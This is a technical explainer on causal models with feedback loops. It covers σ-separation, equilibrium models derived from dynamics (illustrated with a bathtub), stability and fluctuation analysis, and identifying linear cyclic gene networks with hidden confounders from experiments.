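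Much work with causal graphs depends on d-separation, a rule for working out from an acyclic graph which variables are independent once we know certain others. To apply it, we check every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A collider is a variable on the path where two arrowheads meet. A path is blocked if it contains a known variable that isn't a collider, or if it contains a collider and we know neither the collider nor any of its effects. If all paths are blocked, the two variables are independent given what we know.

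The rule still holds for many linear models with loops, but it fails for nonlinear ones. Take four independent standard normal disturbances and

```
X₁ = E₁
X₂ = E₂
X₃ = ½ tanh(X₁) X₄ + E₃
X₄ = ½ tanh(X₂) X₃ + E₄
```

so that X₁ and X₂ control how strongly X₃ and X₄ affect each other. The loop gain is ¼ tanh(X₁) tanh(X₂), which always lies between −¼ and ¼, and the model is simple. (Bongers and colleagues use the plain products X₁X₄ and X₂X₃ instead and describe that model as uniquely solvable for every subset. This is a mistake. After do(X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1) it consists of X₃ = X₄ + E₃ and X₄ = X₃ + E₄, which almost never have a solution.)

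Two paths connect X₁ and X₂. Conditioning on X₃ blocks the path X₁ → X₃ → X₄ ← X₂, because X₃ isn't a collider on it. Conditioning on X₄ blocks the path X₁ → X₃ ← X₄ ← X₂ for the same reason. So X₁ and X₂ should be independent given X₃ and X₄, according to d-separation.

To see whether they are, we can write down the joint density. Turkoglu and colleagues give the general formula: work out the disturbances from the observed values, take their density, and multiply by the absolute value of a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the equations stretch or compress the space of values. With φ for the normal density, this gives

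φ(x₁) φ(x₂) φ(x₃ − ½ tanh(x₁) x₄) φ(x₄ − ½ tanh(x₂) x₃) × (1 − ¼ tanh(x₁) tanh(x₂)).

X₁ and X₂ are dependent given X₃ and X₄ because the last factor, the Jacobian determinant, contains both x₁ and x₂ and can't be written as a function of x₁ times a function of x₂. Each of the first four factors contains only one of the two, so X₁ and X₂ would be independent given X₃ and X₄ without the determinant.

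The reason is that a loop with negative gain dampens disturbances, as in the market, and so keeps X₃ and X₄ closer to zero. When both are near zero, the gain is slightly more likely to be negative, which means that X₁ and X₂ have opposite signs. At X₃ = X₄ = 0 they have the same sign about 46% of the time instead of 50%. The effect is small here, but with enough data, an algorithm that infers graphs from independences would reject the correct graph. In a linear model the determinant is a constant, so it can't create a dependence. This is why d-separation carries over to linear models with a unique solution, provided that each equation has a disturbance and the disturbances have a density. d-separation also holds for discrete variables under a solvability condition.

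Forré and Mooij developed a weaker rule, σ-separation, for the general case. It uses strongly connected components, the largest groups in which every variable can reach every other along the arrows. The supplement by Bongers and colleagues defines a path as σ-blocked by a set of known variables if at least one of these holds:

- the path begins or ends at a known variable;
- it contains a collider that is neither known nor a cause, direct or indirect, of a known variable;
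- it contains a known variable between its ends that isn't a collider and points along the path to a neighbour in a different strongly connected component.

Two variables are σ-separated if every path between them is σ-blocked. σ-separation differs substantially from d-separation only in the last part of the third condition. In the example, X₃ points to X₄, which is in the same component, so knowing X₃ doesn't block the path. X₄ is a collider, so knowing it doesn't block the path either. σ-separation therefore doesn't imply that X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₃ and X₄, but it correctly implies that they are independent when we know neither X₃ nor X₄.

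The proof replaces each loop by its solution, which requires each strongly connected component to be uniquely solvable. Here X₃ becomes (E₃ + ½ tanh(X₁) E₄)/(1 − ¼ tanh(X₁) tanh(X₂)), and X₄ has a similar formula. The resulting model is acyclic and has the same distribution, so ordinary d-separation applies to it. In this model, X₁ and X₂ both point to X₃ and to X₄. The model is useful only for reading off independences, because it has no arrow between X₃ and X₄, and an intervention on one would wrongly leave the other unchanged.

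The standard rules for computing causal effects and several algorithms for finding causal graphs also work for simple SCMs if σ-separation replaces d-separation. However, a graph with a loop implies fewer independences than an acyclic graph with a similar number of arrows, so observational data rule out fewer candidate graphs.

### Other meanings for a cycle

So far, a cyclic graph has described values that settle while the disturbances stay fixed. Poole and Crowley show in *Cyclic Causal Models with Discrete Variables* that this reading causes problems with yes-or-no variables. Suppose Ann and Bob each decide whether to go out, and each decision depends on the other with some randomness. For each combination of disturbances, Ann's equation gives her response to each of Bob's choices, and Bob's equation gives his response to each of hers. In one possible combination, Ann copies Bob and Bob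 does the opposite of Ann, so no pair of choices satisfies both equations. If the disturbances are independent and no response is certain, that combination has a positive probability, so the SCM isn't solvable. Dependent disturbances can exclude the contradictory combinations, but there may still be two solutions, for example when each copies the other.

Their alternative is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Ann and Bob repeatedly take turns deciding, with new randomness each time. Their decisions keep changing, but the share of time spent in each combination of decisions settles in the long run. These shares form the stationary distribution, which defines the meaning of the graph. An intervention fixes one person's decision and leads to a new stationary distribution. As long as no response is certain, there is always exactly one stationary distribution.

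The graph and the probabilities aren't enough to determine the equilibrium distribution. In an example from Poole and Crowley, retold here with Ann and Bob, Ann avoids Bob and Bob follows Ann. Ann goes out with probability 0.1 if Bob does and 0.9 if he doesn't. Bob goes out with probability 0.9 if Ann does and 0.1 if she doesn't. A third variable is true with probability 0.9 if they made the same choice and 0.1 if not. If Ann decides first in each round, Bob has just followed her when we observe them, and the third variable is true 82% of the time. If Bob decides first, Ann has just avoided him, and it is true 18% of the time. In both cases, each of them goes out half the time. Poole and Crowley derive a limit on how much the order can matter in a graph of this form, which is 80 percentage points for these numbers. The modeler thus avoids the question of solvability but has to know the order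 of events, which is often easier for a system with known steps.

Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2026), in *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding*, build on a 2002 proposal by Lauritzen and Richardson. They group variables that reach equilibrium together into blocks and connect the variables within each block with undirected lines. Arrows run only from earlier blocks to later ones, so there are no cycles of arrows. Bidirected edges connect blocks whose disturbances are dependent. The graph can be used for familiar tasks such as choosing which variables to control for.

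The graph does not show the direction of influence inside a block, because the lines there depend only on the joint distribution of the block given its causes. With price and quantity in one block, the two firewood towns with matching data get the same graph, although sellers respond to quantity in only one of them. This seems fine for neighbours who influence each other symmetrically, but it does not help a council that needs to know the effect of fixing the price by law.

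Neither approach deals directly with the moody roommates, where fixed disturbances allow several settled states. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) adds a selection rule to the model to specify which equilibrium occurs. The paper is about games, where each player's best action depends on what the others do and there is often more than one equilibrium. An intervention may change a mechanism, a payoff, the set of players or the selection rule itself, after which one solves the model again. If the solution is unique, the rule has no effect. For the roommates, the rule could be "the state they reach from yesterday's moods". A housewarming party that lifts a gloomy pair into the cheerful state would then change the selection without changing either equation.

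Once the rule has picked a solution, small interventions have well-defined effects near it, as long as the equations' matrix of derivatives there is invertible. At the cheerful solution, slightly better news for the first roommate raises that roommate's mood by 1/(1 − 0.03), or about 1.03, times the size of the news. At the neutral solution, the same formula gives 1/(1 − 4) = −⅓, so the mood would fall by a third of the size of the news, to another solution that the roommates would never reach. The formula doesn't cover large changes, such as bad news worth 0.6, which makes the cheerful solution disappear.

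A selection rule makes the model complete, but equilibrium data may not be enough to justify it. If all the pairs of roommates in a survey are cheerful, we can't tell from the survey whether gloomy pairs are impossible or whether these pairs just started out in a good mood. To find out, we would need to know how the roommates became cheerful, or make an intervention large enough to change their mood.

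## A bathtub at equilibrium: what an intervention means when a system settles

If we know how a system changes over time, we can derive its equilibrium equations instead of guessing them, and we can check whether it reaches equilibrium. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, do this for systems described by each variable's rate of change. They set all the rates to zero and turn the resulting equations into an SCM. The SCM predicts interventions correctly only under certain conditions, which even a system as simple as a bathtub doesn't meet.

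### From rates of change to structural equations

Their main example is a row of weights joined by springs. Suppose two balls lie on a line between two walls 3 metres apart. Identical springs connect the left wall to ball 1, ball 1 to ball 2, and ball 2 to the right wall. Friction eventually brings the balls to rest, and then the forces on each ball cancel. With q₁ and q₂ for their distances from the left wall, this means

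```
0 = (q₂ − q₁) − q₁          forces on ball 1
0 = (3 − q₂) − (q₂ − q₁)    forces on ball 2
```

Solving each equation for the position of its own ball gives the SCM

```
q₁ = q₂/2
q₂ = (q₁ + 3)/2
```

This is a loop with a gain of 1/4, and its solution is q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 2. If someone holds ball 2 at 2.4 metres, ball 1 comes to rest at 1.2 metres. Mass and friction don't appear in the SCM, so the SCM is the same whether the balls wobble for an hour or creep into place.

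Setting the rates of change to zero removes the information about which variable each equation belongs to. For example, nothing in "0 = (q₂ − q₁) − q₁" marks it as the equation for ball 1. Mooij and colleagues therefore label each equilibrium equation with the variable whose rate it came from, and a perfect intervention on a variable replaces the equation with that label. This agrees with what happens over time. To hold X at a value ξ, we can add κ(ξ − X) to its original rate of change f. The added term pulls X back whenever it strays, and the equilibrium equation becomes 0 = f + κ(ξ − X). If f stays bounded, this turns into X = ξ as κ grows without limit.

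They call a system stable if it has exactly one equilibrium and reaches it from every starting state. If the system is also stable under an intervention, it settles in the state given by the changed equilibrium equations. Writing the equations as an SCM requires a further condition. For each variable, the system must be stable when we hold that variable's direct causes fixed, possibly along with other variables, but leave the variable itself free. Its settled value is then a function of its direct causes, and this function is its structural equation. If all of this holds both before and after an intervention, we get the same model whether we intervene on the differential equations and then derive an SCM, or derive the SCM first and then intervene on it.

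These conditions are strict. In a standard model of rabbits and wolves, the two populations rise and fall forever, so the system isn't stable. If the number of wolves is held fixed, the system is stable only when there are enough wolves to make the rabbits die out. With too few, any rabbits multiply without limit, so the equilibrium at zero rabbits is unstable. Mooij and colleagues also consider this case, but they describe the system as stable for almost any number of wolves, with the rabbits dying out.

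The conditions also imply that each variable appears in the equation for its own rate of change. Otherwise, if someone held its causes fixed, nothing would bring it to rest.

### The bathtub

The water depth in a bathtub doesn't appear in the equation for its own rate of change. The depth rises when more water flows in than out and falls when less does, and for given flows it changes at the same rate whether the tub is full or nearly empty. If someone fixed the inflow at 2 and the outflow at 1, the water would rise forever. If they fixed both at 2, the water could stay at any depth.

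In a real tub, the depth affects the outflow. Mooij simplifies a model that Iwasaki and Simon published in 1994, and describes the tub at equilibrium with three equations:

```
f₁:  O = I        outflow equals inflow
f₂:  O = K√P      outflow through a drain of area K at pressure P
f₃:  P = gD       pressure at the drain under water of depth D
```

The inflow I, the drain area K and the gravitational acceleration g are exogenous. With I = 2, K = 1 and g = 10, the outflow is 2, the pressure is 4 and the depth is 0.4.

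Suppose a plumber doubles the drain area to K = 2. At first the outflow doubles to 4, because the pressure is still 4. The water level then falls until the pressure is 1, when the outflow is 2 again and the depth is 0.1. So at equilibrium the drain area affects the pressure and the depth but not the outflow. With the original drain, moving the tub to a planet with half the gravity would double the depth to 0.8 and change neither the pressure nor the outflow.

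### Which equation determines which variable

Simon's causal ordering gives a way to derive these effects without solving the equations. The first step is to find equations that determine some of the unknowns on their own. In the bathtub, f₁ has only one unknown, the outflow O, so it determines O. Given O, the only unknown in f₂ is P, and given P, the only unknown in f₃ is D. The order is therefore O → P → D. The drain area appears in f₂, so it can affect P and D but not O.

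Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020) prove in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* that a faster method gives the same result. It starts with a perfect matching, which pairs each equation with one unknown that appears in it and uses every unknown exactly once. For each equation, we then draw arrows from its other unknowns to the one paired with it. We merge unknowns that lie on a loop into a cluster and solve for them together. A system may have several perfect matchings, but they all give the same clusters in the same order. The bathtub has only one, which pairs f₁ with O, f₂ with P and f₃ with D. In the three-equation market model, supply, demand and price form a single cluster.

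The method depends only on which variables appear in which equations, so we still have to check that each cluster has a unique solution. For example, if supply and demand had the same slope with respect to price, the market would have a perfect matching but no unique price.

The bathtub is a feedback system, since depth raises pressure, pressure raises outflow, and outflow lowers depth. But its causal ordering at equilibrium has no loop. Desai and colleagues show that whether a loop remains can depend on the type of controller. In a heated room, for example, the settled temperature T equals the heating power u, in suitable units. A simple controller sets the power in proportion to how far the room is below 20 degrees, u = k(20 − T). Then T and u form a cluster, and the room settles at 16 degrees with k = 4 and at 18 with k = 9. A controller with integral action keeps adjusting the power until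 the difference is zero. The equation 0 = 20 − T then determines T on its own, T determines u, and k affects neither. On a day so cold that the heater runs at full power, u determines T instead.

### Three ways to set the depth

To make the water 0.1 deep without changing the drain area, someone could cut the tub down to that height. The pressure is then 1, the drain carries an outflow of 1, which is half the inflow, and the rest spills over the rim. This intervention replaces f₁, because the outflow through the drain no longer equals the inflow.

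They could also block the drain once the water is 0.1 deep and lead the inflow straight to the outflow pipe. This replaces f₂ and leaves the outflow at 2. Or they could seal the tub with a lid at a height of 0.1 and keep it full. This replaces f₃, because the water then leaves under a pressure that no longer depends on the depth.

| What someone does | Equation replaced | Outflow | Pressure | Depth |
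|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Cut the rim down to 0.1 | f₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Block the drain and reroute the inflow | f₂ | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Seal the full tub at 0.1 | f₃ | 2 | 4 | 0.1 |

As with the fixed price in the market, do(D = 0.1) doesn't distinguish between these interventions, so Mooij writes do(f₁: D = 0.1), do(f₂: D = 0.1) or do(f₃: D = 0.1). The corresponding graph is bipartite, with variables as one kind of node and equations as the other. A line connects each variable to every equation in which it appears, and the causal ordering then gives some of these lines a direction.

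Of the nine ways to replace one of the three equations with a fixed value for O, P or D, six leave a system with a solution. Replacing either f₁ or f₂ can set the pressure, but only replacing f₁ can set the outflow, for example by swapping the faucet for one that delivers 1. If a pump at the drain removed exactly 1 while the old faucet still delivered 2, the equations would require the outflow to be both 1 and 2, and the water in the real tub would keep rising.

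Mooij describes a physical procedure for each of the six solvable interventions and regards this as evidence that the notation is natural. Some are rather contrived. For example, setting the pressure by replacing f₂ requires a blocked drain, a bypass pipe, an extra faucet and a relief valve. But the three ways of setting the depth are enough to show that the ambiguity is real, and two of them are fairly simple.

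Kalinin proposes a similar rule for single constraints such as the gas law. Once someone specifies which variable they hold fixed and which they solve for, the constraint becomes an ordinary structural equation.

### Intervening first or settling first

We can write the bathtub as an SCM in at least two ways. Following the causal ordering gives an acyclic model:

```
O = I
P = (O/K)²
D = P/g
```

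Here do(D = 0.1) replaces f₃, as if someone had sealed the tub, and leaves the outflow at 2. Alternatively, we can label each equation with the variable whose rate it came from. This gives P = gD, O = K√P and D = D + (I − O), as Blom and colleagues report for a version without the square root. Depth appears on both sides of its equation, like price in the last market model. Without interventions, this SCM has the same equilibrium as the first, but do(D = 0.1) now replaces f₁ and the outflow falls to 1. The interventions do(O = 1) and do(P = 1) have no solution, because the depth equation still requires O to equal the inflow of 2.

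Dash warned in 2005 that deriving an equilibrium model and intervening on the dynamics need not commute, so the order can change the result. In the bathtub example, if we let the tub settle, draw the causal ordering and then intervene on the depth, D, nothing else changes, because D comes last in the ordering. If we instead use a hose to hold the depth at 0.1 and then let the tub settle, the pressure and the outflow both fall to 1. The theorem of Mooij and colleagues doesn't apply here because depth doesn't appear in its own rate equation.

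This matters for researchers who infer causal graphs from data. Suppose they measure many settled bathtubs with different faucets and drains. Drain area and outflow will be independent, and so will depth and outflow among tubs with the same pressure, if other features such as gravity vary too. Blom and colleagues show that the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding graphs from such independences, gives a result without a straightforward causal interpretation. A researcher who read O → P → D as a guide to all interventions would conclude that holding the water at a lower level can't affect the outflow. The independences do hold, but the researcher can't work out from them which equation the hose replaces.

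For some systems, naming the equation isn't enough. Suppose that in a closed flask substance A turns into B and B turns back into A, at equal rates per gram. Both rate equations then reduce to A = B at equilibrium, and the amounts depend on how much was there at the start. If the flask starts with 10 grams in total, it settles at 5 grams of each. We could add the equation A + B = 10, but it holds only as long as nobody adds or removes any of either substance. If someone holds A at 8 grams by adding more whenever needed, B also rises to 8, for a total of 16.

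Blom and colleagues note that standard SCMs can't model such dependence on initial conditions, and point to a wider class called causal constraints models, in which each constraint comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds. Mooij places bipartite models between SCMs and causal constraints models, as a compromise between flexibility and ease of reasoning.

### An equilibrium that the system leaves

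So far we have assumed that the tub settles. Whether it does depends on how quickly the pressure and the outflow respond to a change in depth. Blom and colleagues give each of them its own rate equation. With the square root from Mooij's version and a single speed s for both, the model is

```
dD/dt = I − O
dP/dt = s(gD − P)
dO/dt = s(K√P − O)
```

Setting the rates to zero gives the same three equilibrium equations for any s above zero. To see whether the tub returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, we replace the curve √P with its tangent and look at the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix of rates. In continuous time, the system returns if all eigenvalues have negative real parts. For this tub, that means

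s > gK²/(4I).

For the tub to settle, s must be above 1.25 with the original drain and above 5 with the doubled drain. So if s is 3, the tub settles before the plumber's visit but not afterwards. The equations still have the unique solution O = 2, P = 1, D = 0.1, but a small disturbance now starts swings that grow. In a real bathtub, s is large enough to prevent this, but it can happen in systems where a response takes longer to arrive.

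At the boundary, a pair of complex eigenvalues has a real part of exactly zero, and small swings neither die out nor grow. This is called a Hopf point. Desai and colleagues study what happens near it with a simpler loop:

```
dx₁/dt = −c·x₁ − 2x₂ + noise
dx₂/dt = x₁ − c·x₂ + noise
```

Here c is the damping, and the eigenvalues are −c ± i√2. Without a constant push, the only equilibrium is x₁ = x₂ = 0, whatever the damping. If we add a constant push of 1 to the first equation, the equilibrium value of x₂ is 1/(c² + 2), which approaches 0.5 as c approaches 0. With no damping and no noise, a system that starts at rest never settles, and x₂ swings between 0 and 1 forever with a long-run average of 0.5. A researcher who compared only averages would find that the system matches the model, even though it is almost never near the predicted state.

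### How large the fluctuations become

Like the roommates who get fresh news every day, this loop keeps receiving new noise, so x₁ and x₂ keep moving around their equilibrium. To find out by how much, start with a single variable, dx/dt = −cx + noise, where the noise adds variance at a rate of 1. If the variance of x is V, the damping removes variance at a rate of 2cV. The two balance when

−2cV + 1 = 0, so V = 1/(2c).

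Halving the damping therefore doubles the variance. For several variables, the same balance is the Lyapunov equation,

AV + VAᵀ + Σ = 0.

A is the matrix of rates, V contains the variances and covariances of the variables, Σ contains those that the noise adds per unit of time, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. For the two-variable loop with independent noise of rate 1 in each equation, this gives

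```
−2c·V₁₁ − 4V₁₂ + 1 = 0
−2c·V₂₂ + 2V₁₂ + 1 = 0
V₁₁ − 2V₂₂ − 2c·V₁₂ = 0
```

where V₁₁ and V₂₂ are the variances and V₁₂ is the covariance. If c = 1, the solution is V₁₁ = 0.67, V₂₂ = 0.42 and V₁₂ = −0.083, a correlation of about −0.16.

The table shows what happens as the damping falls. The last column covers two signals an observer might read from the loop, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₁ + ½x₂.

| Damping c | Equilibrium x₂ under a push of 1 | Variance of x₁ | Covariance of x₁ and x₂ | Covariance of y₁ and y₂ |
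|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.083 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 7.5 | −0.124 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 75 | −0.125 | 74.9 |

Between the last two rows, the equilibrium hardly moves while the variance of x₁ grows tenfold, and the variance grows without bound as c approaches zero. Rising variance can therefore be a sign of approaching instability that the equilibrium doesn't show. The covariance of x₁ and x₂ is less useful for this because it stays small, since the two variables oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. Desai and colleagues recommend also measuring how strongly signals move together at each frequency. At the loop's own frequency, their measure for x₁ and x₂ grows from 0.48 to 5,300 over the same range of damping.

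For systems that run in steps, the counterpart is the Stein equation. If a system multiplies one variable by ρ at each step and then adds noise of variance 1, the variable's long-run variance V satisfies V = ρ²V + 1, so V = 1/(1 − ρ²). Desai and colleagues give the example of a digital controller that multiplies deviations by −0.5 at a moderate setting and by −0.99 at an aggressive one. The aggressive setting raises the variance from 1.33 to about 50 but leaves the equilibrium at zero. If the multiplier falls below −1, the system no longer settles, like the over-tuned thermostat. The same happens in gradient descent when the steps are too large.

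All of this applies to linear systems. In a nonlinear system, the Lyapunov equation is an approximation that works for small noise, and near a Hopf point the fluctuations may be too large for the approximation to hold.

### Fast loops and slow observers

Desai and colleagues begin with a power converter that has a voltage meter and a current meter. Fast control loops inside the converter respond to electrical noise and affect both readings. To someone who sees only the meters, the readings move together although neither causes the other, and the hidden loops look like a latent confounder.

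The signals y₁ and y₂ in the table behave in the same way, with a correlation between 0.92 and 0.94 at every damping shown. If x₁ and x₂ are unobserved, a graph of the remaining variables needs a bidirected edge y₁ ↔ y₂, and the Lyapunov equation gives its covariance. If a slower variable, such as a setpoint, also affects the loop, the graph has arrows from that variable to the signals, and the equilibrium determines their strength. In the linear model, changing the setpoint changes the averages but not the fluctuations.

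Even someone who observes both x₁ and x₂ may misjudge how x₁ affects x₂. With c = 1, holding x₁ one unit higher raises the settled value of x₂ by one unit, but a regression of x₂ on x₁ gives a slope of −0.125, which has the wrong sign. Desai and colleagues add a slowly varying test signal to the equation for x₁ and use it as an instrument, like the toll in the firewood market. The formula then gives 0.99, and a simulation gives 0.97. The estimate falls slightly short of 1 even without sampling error, because the signal changes a little while x₂ is still responding.

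Holding x₁ fixed also creates a different system, whose stability we have to check separately. Without damping, the second equation becomes dx₂/dt = x₁, so holding x₁ at 1 makes x₂ rise forever instead of oscillating.

When modeling a slower system, we can treat a fast loop as already settled only if the loop is stable and recovers much faster than the slower system changes. How much faster depends on the question. Desai and colleagues report results for a platoon of vehicles, in which each vehicle has its own fast control loop and a slower supervisor adjusts them all. When the supervisor was 5 times slower than the loops' slowest recovery, the equilibrium model predicted the speed of the supervisor's response to within 1%. The supervisor had to be about 76 times slower for the model to predict the variance of the supervisor's signal to within 10%. For a power converter, a factor of 8 to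 14 was enough.

A loop can recover quickly and still have large fluctuations. Take two variables that each recover at a rate of 1 and receive independent noise. If they are unconnected, each has a variance of 0.5. If the second also affects the first with a coefficient of 10, the first variable's variance rises to 25.5 and their covariance is 2.5, although both eigenvalues are still −1. In the platoon, disturbances grow this way as they pass from vehicle to vehicle. With sixteen vehicles, a supervisor that ignored the shared fluctuations would overestimate the information in its readings about a hundredfold.

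## Gene and protein networks: identifying loops with hidden common causes

Genes and proteins in a living cell influence one another in loops, usually much faster than anyone can measure, and researchers record only some of the genes and proteins involved. But biologists can switch off one gene, measure the others, and then do the same with the next gene. *Causal discovery for linear cyclic models with latent variables* (Hyttinen, 2010) gives signalling inside human T-cells as an example of a system that has loops and hidden confounders and that researchers can experiment on. *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) shows which experiments are enough to identify every coefficient of such a system if its equations are linear.

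### From experiments to coefficients

Take three genes whose activity levels, measured from their averages, form a loop:

```
X = 0.5Z + e_X
Y = 0.5X + e_Y
Z = 0.5Y + e_Z
```

Each disturbance has variance 1. The unrecorded stage of the cell's division cycle affects both X and Y, so e_X and e_Y have a covariance of 0.5. The researchers don't know the coefficients or which arrows exist.

Regressing Y on X and Z in untouched cells gives coefficients of 0.84 and 0.11, but the direct effects are 0.5 and 0. Without the confounder, both coefficients would be 0.4, which is still wrong because the loop alone biases the regression.

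Now they randomise X by setting it to random values in different cells. This removes the arrow from Z to X and the bidirected edge between X and Y. Each extra unit of X raises Y by 0.5 and Z by 0.25. In another experiment they randomise Z, and each extra unit of Z raises X by 0.5 and Y by 0.25.

Let a be the direct effect of X on Y and b the direct effect of Z on Y. In each experiment, Y responds directly to the randomised gene and also to the change in the gene left free:

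```
0.5  = a + 0.25b     X randomised
0.25 = b + 0.5a      Z randomised
```

The only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0. The cell cycle does not affect the calculation, because the randomised values are independent of it.

With more variables, each experiment gives equations of the same form,

t(i→u) = b(i→u) + Σⱼ t(i→j) b(j→u).

Here i is a randomised variable, u is a variable left free, and the sum runs over the other variables left free. The t's are the measured effects and the b's are the unknown direct effects. (If an experiment randomises several variables at once, the t's are the coefficients from a regression on all of them.) Each variable u has its own set of equations, so a network of 100 genes requires solving 100 small systems with 99 unknowns each. When noise makes the equations inconsistent, the algorithm, called LLC, uses the least-squares solution.

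### The pair condition

The two experiments don't determine what acts on Z. They give only one equation for it, 0.25 = c + 0.5d, where c is the direct effect of X on Z and d that of Y on Z. The true values are c = 0 and d = 0.5, but c = 0.25 and d = 0 fit as well. To see that no further analysis of the same data could help, put the equation for Y into the one for Z:

Z = 0.25X + (0.5e_Y + e_Z).

A model with this equation has an arrow from X to Z, none from Y to Z, and a confounder between Y and Z. It matches the true model in untouched cells, in cells with X randomised, and in cells with Z randomised. Researchers who relied on this model would not try to lower Z by blocking Y, although that would work.

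Hyttinen and colleagues rule this out with the pair condition, which requires that for every ordered pair of variables (i, u), at least one experiment randomises i while leaving u free and recording it. They prove that this condition is sufficient to identify all coefficients of a simple linear model, and that it is also necessary if researchers use only variances and covariances. Identifying the covariance of two disturbances requires an experiment that leaves both variables free, and data from cells without any intervention meet this requirement for all pairs. A single missing pair (i, u) can leave every coefficient in the equation for u undetermined, because a change in one coefficient can offset a change in another.

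Randomising each gene once, on its own, satisfies the pair condition. Experiments on several genes at a time can reduce the number. For six genes, four experiments are enough if they randomise genes 1, 2 and 3, then 3, 4 and 5, then 5, 6 and 1, and finally 2, 4 and 6. Each gene then takes part in a different pair of experiments, so for any two genes some experiment randomises one and leaves the other free. With K experiments this works for up to

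K! / (⌊K/2⌋! ⌈K/2⌉!)

variables, or 252 for ten experiments. The catch is that each experiment has to randomise about half the genes at once.

Different laboratories also tend to measure different genes. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets*, show that the pair condition still applies when data sets share only some variables, under a slightly stronger assumption about loop gains. An experiment that randomises i counts for the pair (i, u) only if the laboratory measured u. They expect most collections of studies to fall well short of meeting the condition for every pair, and in their simulations this left the great majority of direct effects undetermined. They therefore add the assumption of faithfulness, which says that two variables are independent only if the graph implies it, not because effects happen to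 cancel. This assumption helps most when the network has few arrows and little confounding.

### What the coefficients leave out

Even a complete set of experiments at equilibrium doesn't show whether a gene regulates itself. If X raises Y with a coefficient of 1 and Y represses itself with a coefficient of −1, then Y = X − Y + e_Y, which settles at Y = 0.5X + 0.5e_Y. A gene with no self-repression, a coefficient of 0.5 and half the noise has the same equilibrium, and differs only in how it reaches it.

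The coefficients also don't reliably show whether a system is stable. In an example from Hyttinen and colleagues, three variables form a stable system, but leaving one out gives a model of the other two with coefficients −1.34 and 0.9. Their product, the loop gain, is −1.21, so the two-variable model would oscillate with growing swings if its variables updated in turn. The full system settles because the path through the omitted variable takes an extra step. A fitted loop gain below −1 may therefore mean only that a variable is missing.

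### Trying the linear method

Hyttinen and colleagues tested LLC on simulated networks of ten observed variables, using data from the undisturbed system and from ten experiments, each intervening on one variable. With enough samples, LLC recovered linear networks well, including those with loops and hidden variables. A method that allows neither tended to get worse with more data, because it added false arrows to account for correlations it couldn't otherwise fit. When the true equations were nonlinear, a method for yes-or-no variables did better than LLC.

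They then applied it to data from the DREAM challenges, in which teams reconstruct simulated but biologically plausible gene networks of 10 to 100 genes. The data contain the steady state of every gene after one gene is partly or completely disabled. Because these aren't randomised experiments with many samples, they adapted the method by subtracting the steady state of the untouched network and taking the slope of each gene's change against the disabled gene's change. If disabling a gene lowers it by 2 units and another gene by 1, the total effect of the first on the second is 0.5. This treats the response as a straight line all the way down to zero activity, which is a strong assumption.

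*Combining Experiments to Discover Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables* (Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines, 2010) applied the method's forerunner to measurements of signalling proteins in human immune cells.

### When the wiring is known

Sometimes biologists know from earlier work which arrows can exist, but can't randomise anything. In the three-gene loop, this knowledge isn't enough. There are seven unknowns, namely three coefficients, three variances and the covariance due to the cell cycle, and the data contain only six variances and covariances. Without the cell cycle there are six of each, but still two solutions. One has all coefficients equal to 0.5 and variances of 1, and the other has coefficients of 2 and variances of 4. (The loop gain is then 8, so anyone who knows that the loop settles by repeated adjustment can discard that solution.)

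Now add an observed gene W that acts only on X and shares no hidden cause with the others, so that X = W + 0.5Z + e_X. W is an instrument for the equations of Y and Z, and the formula from the firewood market gives 0.5 for both coefficients. The equation for X has two direct causes, W and Z, so W alone is not enough. But we now know the coefficient of Y in the equation for Z, so we can compute Z − 0.5Y, the part of Z that Y doesn't explain. This is e_Z, which moves Z and is unrelated to e_X. It can serve as a second instrument:

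Cov(e_Z, X)/Cov(e_Z, Z) = 0.5.

*Half-Trek Criterion for Generic Identifiability of Linear Structural Equation Models* (Foygel, Draisma and Drton, 2012) gives a rule for recognising graphs where such a sequence of steps succeeds. A half-trek is a path that starts with an arrow or a bidirected edge and then follows arrows forwards, such as W → X → Y. For each variable, the criterion requires as many sources as the variable has direct causes. The sources must not share a bidirected edge with the variable. A half-trek must lead from each source to a different direct cause, and these half-treks must not meet on their forward parts. If a half-trek also leads from the variable to a source, as from X to Z here, we have to solve the source's equation first.

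A computer can check the criterion quickly even for large graphs, with or without loops. If the graph passes, then for almost all values of the coefficients, each coefficient is a ratio of expressions in the covariances. The exceptions matter in practice because the formulas divide by zero if, for example, W has no effect on X. Foygel and colleagues also give a condition under which infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data. Some graphs meet neither this condition nor the criterion.

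The criterion relies on pairs of variables without a common hidden cause. In a cell, one hidden factor such as the division cycle may affect almost every gene, and then few such pairs remain. Barber, Drton and colleagues (2022), in *Half-Trek Criterion for Identifiability of Latent Variable Models*, use the fact that a single factor leaves a pattern. If it affects genes 1 to 4 with strengths γ₁ to γ₄, the covariance of disturbances i and j is γᵢγⱼ, so

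ω₁₃ω₂₄ = ω₁₄ω₂₃.

Such equations replace the missing zeros. In a clinical trial example, a patient characteristic affects all outcomes, and the new criterion identifies two effects that can't be identified using bidirected edges alone. The modeller has to know which variables each hidden factor affects, and the factors must be independent of one another. Searching over large sets of factors also quickly becomes too slow.

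### Disturbances that aren't normal

If the disturbances are independent and not normally distributed, researchers can learn much more from untouched cells. Independent component analysis looks for combinations of the measured variables that are independent of one another. With normal disturbances, infinitely many sets of combinations qualify. Without them, there is only one, apart from order and scale. For the three-gene loop without the cell cycle, the method returns

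```
X − 0.5Z
Y − 0.5X
Z − 0.5Y
```

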